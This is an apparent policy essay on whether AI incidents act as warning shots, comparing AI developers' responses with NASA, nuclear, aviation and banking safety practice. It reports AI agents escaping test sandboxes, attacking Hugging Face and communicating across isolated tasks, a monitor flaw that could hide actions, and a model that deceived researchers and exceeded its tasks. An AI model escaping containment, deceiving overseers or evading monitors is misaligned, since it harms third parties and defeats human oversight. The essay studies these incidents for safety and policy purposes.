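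OpenAI announced a second pause in training on September 26 and resumed on October 1. In between, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the agents could escape from hardened virtual machines, find new routes to the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company fixed these flaws before restarting and barred internet access during training.

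The pause lasted only five days, but this restart was better than the one on July 7 because OpenAI had looked for weaknesses that no agent had yet used. It may not have found them all. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had discovered several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to Reuters, OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

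The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a change in standards than either pause. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and gone beyond its assigned tasks. It had not harmed anyone outside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI had released an overly agreeable model despite its testers' doubts, but this time it canceled a launch planned for October. The delay was short, however, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

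Anthropic temporarily paused some of its advanced training as well, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), and in November it delayed a model by six weeks. In August, before some of these steps, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some work "but neither is stopping," which was still true in the autumn.

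### The September calls to slow down

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought that existing models were misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe and that only their limited abilities prevented one. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call, and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public.

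Both companies released new models later in September. They had presumably begun work on those models long before the call, so the releases do not contradict it. But without an agreed measure of the pace, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has slowed down. Anthropic says it supports coordinated limits that others can verify, as one would expect from a company that fears losing a race if it slows down alone.

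Millar doubts that either chief executive has a reason to accept delays that competitors would not accept. He also argues that warnings about future catastrophe draw attention away from the smaller harms AI already causes, and that the faults behind those harms could combine into larger failures. This second argument fits the research on precursors, but it is hard to apply to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI spent heavily on containing agents that had already attacked real systems.

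### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR. In a public statement quoted in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

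The three gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. They write that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he was working on it. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable, and he says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

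OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newer models were to monitor.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the rule is new or unclear. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons to withhold details, but without those details outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

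The dismissals could discourage warnings whatever the motive. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an outside evaluator, and who does not know which rule he broke, has a reason to say less. The three reported that former colleagues were already afraid to speak, though they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to limit METR's work, even though Altman had promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Three weeks after the firings, METR and Redwood published the flaws they had found. But they had done that review earlier in the year, so its publication does not show what access they had after the firings.

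### Whether warning shots work

People in AI policy call an incident a "warning shot" if they expect it to shock governments or companies into acting before something worse happens. Optimists argue that weak models will try and fail to cause harm many times before any model can cause a disaster, so there should be plenty of warnings.

The writer Gwern calls this reasoning circular in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. By definition, a warning shot does no serious harm, so a skeptic can always dismiss it as a minor bug. Calling an incident a warning shot is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact or observation," and people who promise to worry once they see one are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and people made jokes and songs about it. Gwern compares this response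 to normalization of deviance and to the way people take comfort from Cold War near misses.

The circularity disappears if people judge an incident by what it reveals about the risk, whether or not anyone reacts. They can also say in advance what would change their minds, as OpenAI had tried to do with its Critical level. Many people took the Hugging Face attack seriously even though nothing catastrophic had happened, which counts against the strong form of Gwern's prediction that there would be no warning shots.

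Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, accept that warning shots may come but doubt that people will use them well. In *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they recall an argument from around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025, models had done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug."

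They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. They compare this to Covid-19, when even the possibility that the virus had escaped from a laboratory did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They think a minor disaster could lead to strong measures only if officials had already prepared them, much as some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

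AI developers may also be unable to learn from incidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can trace an AI's behavior to its causes in the same way, so developers retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

The events of 2026 support some of this. OpenAI responded seriously, but its search through old training records suggested a possible cause without establishing one. Much of its effort went into stronger sandboxes and better monitors, which would be the right response if the main danger is a model that engineers can contain. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligent model would defeat any such barrier, so they think better sandboxes may only encourage developers to go further. The July attack cannot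 settle their disagreement with OpenAI, which is mainly about future models.

### Why some incidents registered and others did not

Another explanation, from *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, is that whether an incident gets a response depends largely on how it is presented. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that the July incidents mattered, whereas the Mythos escape was hard to find in a long document and the details of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms. The table compares four of the cases.

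| Incident | Harm | What was new | Named victim | Developer's presentation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Several successful attacks | AI did 80–90% of the work | No | Prominent public report | Wide coverage, one hearing |
| Mexican agencies | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Little | Yes | No dedicated alert | Little |
| Mythos Preview's escape | None reported | Model escaped and posted online unprompted | No | Part of a 244-page document | Little |
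| Hugging Face | Private source code copied | Large group of agents attacked on its own | Yes | Public announcement and reports | Pauses, letters, record reviews |

The amount of harm does not explain the pattern, because the Mexican attacks probably did more harm than the attack on Hugging Face. The Mexican attacks also had a named victim, so that was not enough either. Novelty alone does not explain it, since Mythos had already escaped without instructions. The way incidents were presented fits the pattern better, but Anthropic publicized GTG-1002 heavily and interest still faded.

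The table also omits who could be blamed, which may be the most important difference. In the first two cases, hackers chose to attack someone, so officials could blame the hackers. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI had no outside attacker to blame, and the attorneys general had a company to write to. OpenAI's presentation was frank partly because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself quiet.

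If presentation matters as much as the essay suggests, developers have a great deal of control over which warnings the public hears. They also have a commercial reason to describe their own failures in the least alarming way, or to report them deep in a long technical document.

Four cases are far too few to choose between these explanations. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some feature, that feature would match the pattern of strong and weak responses one time in 16. Someone who tried ten such features would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one match. The cases were also not independent. The incident that drew the strongest response was the last of the four, and by July 2026 officials had been hearing about AI-run attacks for eight months. GTG-1002 and the Mexican attacks may have made people more willing to take the Hugging Face incident seriously, even though neither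 seemed to change much at the time.

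## Practices that make organizations act on warnings

An organization's response to a warning depends less on publicity and memory if the organization has decided in advance what it will do. Most remedies for discounting warnings therefore set a limit, a reporting channel or a payment before an incident gives anyone a reason to argue about it.

### Limits that a team cannot move by itself

The baseline for acceptable damage shifts when reviewers compare new damage with the damage they last accepted. Reviewers can prevent this by writing down a limit before the first incident and comparing damage with both the original and current standards at every review. For the O-rings, the original standard was no erosion. In November 1985 managers called erosion of 0.075 inch "within previously accepted experience." It would have been harder for them to describe it that way if the same chart had listed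 the original limit of zero.

Organizations need a way to change limits, because engineers sometimes discover that one was too strict. This becomes dangerous when the people who need the change also approve it. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia therefore recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set technical standards, grant all waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

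An approver from outside the team needs its own engineers, so that it doesn't depend on the team's analysis, and it needs to have no stake in the deadline. NASA headquarters was outside the booster project when it waived the requirement for a backup seal in March 1983, but it relied on what the project told it and was itself responsible for keeping the shuttle flying.

It is hard to tell whether the reform made the shuttle safer. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but that is too few to rule out a disaster rate as high as 13% per flight. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both declined to approve a launch because foam might break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not prove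 him right. But the objection reached the person making the decision, unlike the objections raised the night before the Challenger launch.

AI companies' safety policies also set limits in advance, and OpenAI's policy led the company to pause some of its work on Astra. But each company interprets its own policy and can change it. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification.

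This makes a moving baseline easier to see, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change. SB 53 does not require annual outside audits. According to Mission Local, an earlier California bill would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

A stopping rule should also state the conditions for restarting work. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after repairing the flaw its agents had used. The repair alone would not have satisfied a rule that required someone outside the testing team to first see evidence that the agents would no longer attack OpenAI's systems.

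### Presenting an escape as a near disaster

Outcome bias makes a lucky escape look like a success, so the wording of an incident report matters. In the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people took more precautions when they saw an event as a disaster that almost happened. An organization can encourage this view by requiring every report to describe what one more failure would have caused. For example, someone reporting OpenAI's findings of July 5 could accurately have written either that staff found and removed an unauthorized account, or that agents had controlled an internal service for more than a week and nobody knew how much further they could have gone. Only the second description gives a reader much reason to keep the tests stopped.

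Most of the evidence for this remedy comes from scenarios that people read once. The remedy's effect could wear off in an organization that describes every fault as a near catastrophe, because the description would no longer help people tell serious incidents from trivial ones. Reports should therefore also estimate how likely the disaster was.

Leaders can also influence how people interpret incidents. NASA recognized more near misses on its unmanned missions when its leaders stressed safety. Madsen told ScienceBlog that leaders have to act on what they say, because employees are very good at noticing what managers really value. A manager who praises safety but rewards only punctual launches will probably get few reports. The NASA study was observational, so other changes during those years may explain part of the result.

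### Getting people to report

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System after TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974. United Airlines had warned its own pilots of the danger before the crash, but the warning had not reached other airlines. People in aviation send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the sender, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

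Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. The system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. This is good evidence that people trust the system, but it does not show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

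The same design did much worse on the railroads, for which NASA also runs a confidential reporting system. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Protecting people who report is therefore not enough if their employers see no benefit in taking part.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did. The developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Harm from a general-purpose model can also show up in a hospital, a bank or a school, where the people who notice it may not know whom to tell.

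A legal duty to report can make companies disclose incidents they would not report voluntarily. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

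Mandatory reporting systems usually cover only serious harm, and companies have less reason to be frank with an agency that can punish them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits.

Fear of lawsuits is also a large reason AI companies share so little. Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. He hoped companies would contribute their own records, but they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a frank account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. The risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while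 about 2,000 similar suits were pending.

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might get faults fixed that would otherwise go unrecorded, but other developers would still learn nothing from the incidents. The practice could also create structural secrecy, because an engineer who receives a requirement without the incident behind it cannot judge how serious the incident was.

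He advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies object less to them and systems for sharing information about software flaws already exist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. The table compares their rules as of December 2026.

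| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enforcement began August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Reportable events | "Critical safety incidents" | Same definition | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
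| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | Same | No general duty |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered | Disputed |

California and New York also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, companies with revenue above $500 million must normally send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws but will publish anonymized summaries of them once a year. California will start in 2027. New York will start in 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

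The two states' definition of a critical safety incident excludes most warning incidents. A theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A model's deception of its developer can count even if it causes no harm, but only if the model uses it to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

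Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the attack on Hugging Face and found it unclear whether the attack qualified. They also point out that a developer may have to investigate an incident to learn whether it meets these conditions, although reports are meant to produce that information. On August 10, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack, the most prominent AI incident of the year, "did not meet the threshold" of the state's first law requiring AI developers to report incidents.

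Even for a reportable incident, California and New York require developers to give only the date, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking whether the developer had seen similar incidents before and what safeguards it would add before restarting. In answering, OpenAI would have had to address the May and June sightings and the July 7 restart. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company required to report only the risk assessments it chooses to make has a reason to make fewer, so the law should set a minimum.

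In Europe, the main uncertainty is whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models. The Next Web points out that the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, but the model behind most of the attack was never for sale. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The law is also vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, although European regulators knew of it and were in contact with the company.

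The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must also keep track of relevant information before a serious incident happens, because it is easily lost or overwritten.

The AI Act has another rule that would help preserve evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering an AI system in a way that could obscure the causes. OpenAI's repair in July happened to erase the agents' messages, so a similar rule could be useful for developers testing unreleased models.

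Regulators have begun to use their powers. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This request was consistent with OpenAI's commercial interest, since a stronger law would bind its competitors too.

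### Scoring how close an incident came

Precursor programs reduce outcome bias by estimating the chance that each incident would have become a disaster, given what had already failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats an event as a precursor if it had at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of leading to severe core damage, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000.

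The calculation can also show which repair would help most. For the Dresden 1 reactor, analysts assumed that the automatic shutdown was certain to fail and put the risk at about 0.023%. If the shutdown had been working and failed only once in 100 attempts, the risk would have been a hundredth of that. If the shutdown was still certain to fail but the remaining protection had failed 10% of the time rather than 1%, the risk would have been ten times the original estimate. A manager could see from this that the broken sensors mattered a great deal and that the plant was relying heavily on its operators.

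Scores also prevent a count of minor events from hiding a major one. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission's analysts later put the chance of severe core damage at about 1 in 170. A thousand events at the 1 in 1,000,000 threshold would together carry about a sixth of that risk.

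But the analysts could score the damage only after someone had found it. Staff had seen deposits of the acid for years and attributed them to leaks they considered less serious. A precursor program helps people weigh the incidents they recognize, but it helps much less when they have already attributed an incident to a minor cause.

NASA published a handbook on precursor analysis in 2011, the year the shuttle retired. Analysts who follow it consider how an anomaly might recur in a more severe form. Reviewers of the O-rings failed to do this when they compared each burn with earlier ones. Spacecraft are less alike than reactors and fly far less often than reactors run, so spacecraft analysts have to rely more on judgment.

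AI developers would find the nuclear method hard to copy because they replace their models every few months, and a conditional probability based on one model's behavior may be badly wrong for the next. Unlike reactor operators, though, developers can safely repeat an incident many times in a sealed copy of the system and see how often it gets worse. The UK AI Security Institute did something like this when it replayed the July attack by Mythos 5, and OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape before it resumed training in October.

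Suppose agents take over an internal service and the developer replays the incident 200 times in a replica. If the agents get out of the replica in 30 runs and monitors miss 6 of those escapes, the estimated chance of an undetected escape is 3%. This estimate is far more informative than the original incident's harmless outcome. It would be too low if the agents recognized the replica as a test and behaved better. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise for each new model.

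### Saving for a crisis that nobody expects

Telling bankers about past crises may not help much if they expect this time to be different, and a bank that charges borrowers for the risk of a crisis can lose business to one that does not. From 2000 to 2016, Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, tried to get around both problems by requiring every bank, whatever its managers believed, to build up reserves in good years for losses expected over the whole economic cycle. These reserves are often called dynamic provisions.

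A simplified, made-up example shows how dynamic provisions work. A bank has loans of €100 million and loses €0.2 million in each of nine good years, then €3.4 million in each of three bad ones. Its losses average €1 million a year. Under ordinary accounting, the bank looks very profitable for nine years, and then its profits fall sharply. With dynamic provisions, it records a €1 million charge every year. This adds €0.8 million to its reserve in each good year, so it has €7.2 million when the crisis begins, enough to cover the losses above €1 million a year.

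The annual charge also makes risky lending look less profitable during the boom, which reduces the reward for ignoring a rare shock. Because the rule is automatic, supervisors don't have to persuade a highly profitable bank that it is in danger. In *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, Herring regards this as one of the rule's main strengths, since supervisors have little influence in a boom and a great deal after a crash.

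The reserves helped Spanish banks absorb losses in the crisis after 2008 but were much too small. In 2012 the Spanish government had to ask other eurozone countries for up to €100 billion to support its banks. Herring thinks the reserves probably reduced the damage, but says no one could have expected them to cover losses that large. He finds it highly implausible that they made investors complacent about Spanish banks, as some people have suggested.

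Herring calls the policy a partial answer for several reasons. The Banco de España estimated future losses from only one cycle, the most recent. If the crisis in the example were twice as severe, the reserve would run out in the second year. The rule did not directly change how banks paid their managers, and nonbank lenders could escape it. He also worries that investors might panic when they saw a bank using up its reserves as losses rose, though a rule announced in advance might reassure them.

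Spain's policy ended because regulators wanted banks in different countries to use the same accounting standards, not because anyone had shown that it failed. Tax authorities and securities regulators tend to dislike reserves for losses that nobody can yet verify. Spain could try the policy only because its central bank had the power to set banks' accounting rules. Stress tests now serve some of the same purpose, but they do not automatically release money when a crisis begins.

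An equivalent for AI developers would be a required level of safety spending that did not fall after a run of harmless incidents. For example, a regulator could make developers reserve a fixed share of their computing power for monitoring and for reproducing past incidents. OpenAI's new monitoring in August used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, so a substantial share is feasible. But Spain could estimate losses from at least one past cycle, while nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so the share would be largely a guess. It might also need to rise with each more capable model.

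Other practices depend less on stable conditions. A rule that someone outside the team must approve a restart makes sense even if nobody can calculate the risk, and people can report a surprising event without knowing how often it happens. Fixed limits fall in between. A developer can keep a rule against unauthorized internet access for years, but a threshold on a particular test may stop being useful once every new model passes it, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge.

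### When there are too many reports and alarms

More reporting helps only if someone can read the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI incidents followed this pattern, a law that covered near misses could multiply the number of reports several hundredfold. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each of 20,000 reports, reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could easily staff this, but a small state office might not be able to.

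Raising the threshold reduces the work but can exclude the most useful warnings, as the state laws do. A vague threshold is no better, because it lets companies decide that a problem does not qualify. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that denied that defects were related to safety, including one that later issued a recall for the same defects. Duplicate rules also waste effort. A 2023 count found at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies.

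Regulators can reduce the burden of reporting without ignoring near misses by varying how much detail they ask for. A company could give brief notice of a severe incident right away and send the full account after containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents, and would let companies combine and anonymize some of them. Regulators could then ask for details when a type of incident was new or becoming more common. This would still depend on companies classifying their incidents honestly.

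False alarms cause a similar problem for stopping rules such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit. A false alert causes little delay if staff can quickly rule it out. But if many alerts take longer to check, the pauses will delay training, and staff will be tempted to class similar alerts as less severe. If the team that loses time to the pauses also classifies the alerts, its standard for severity can loosen even though the written rule stays the same.
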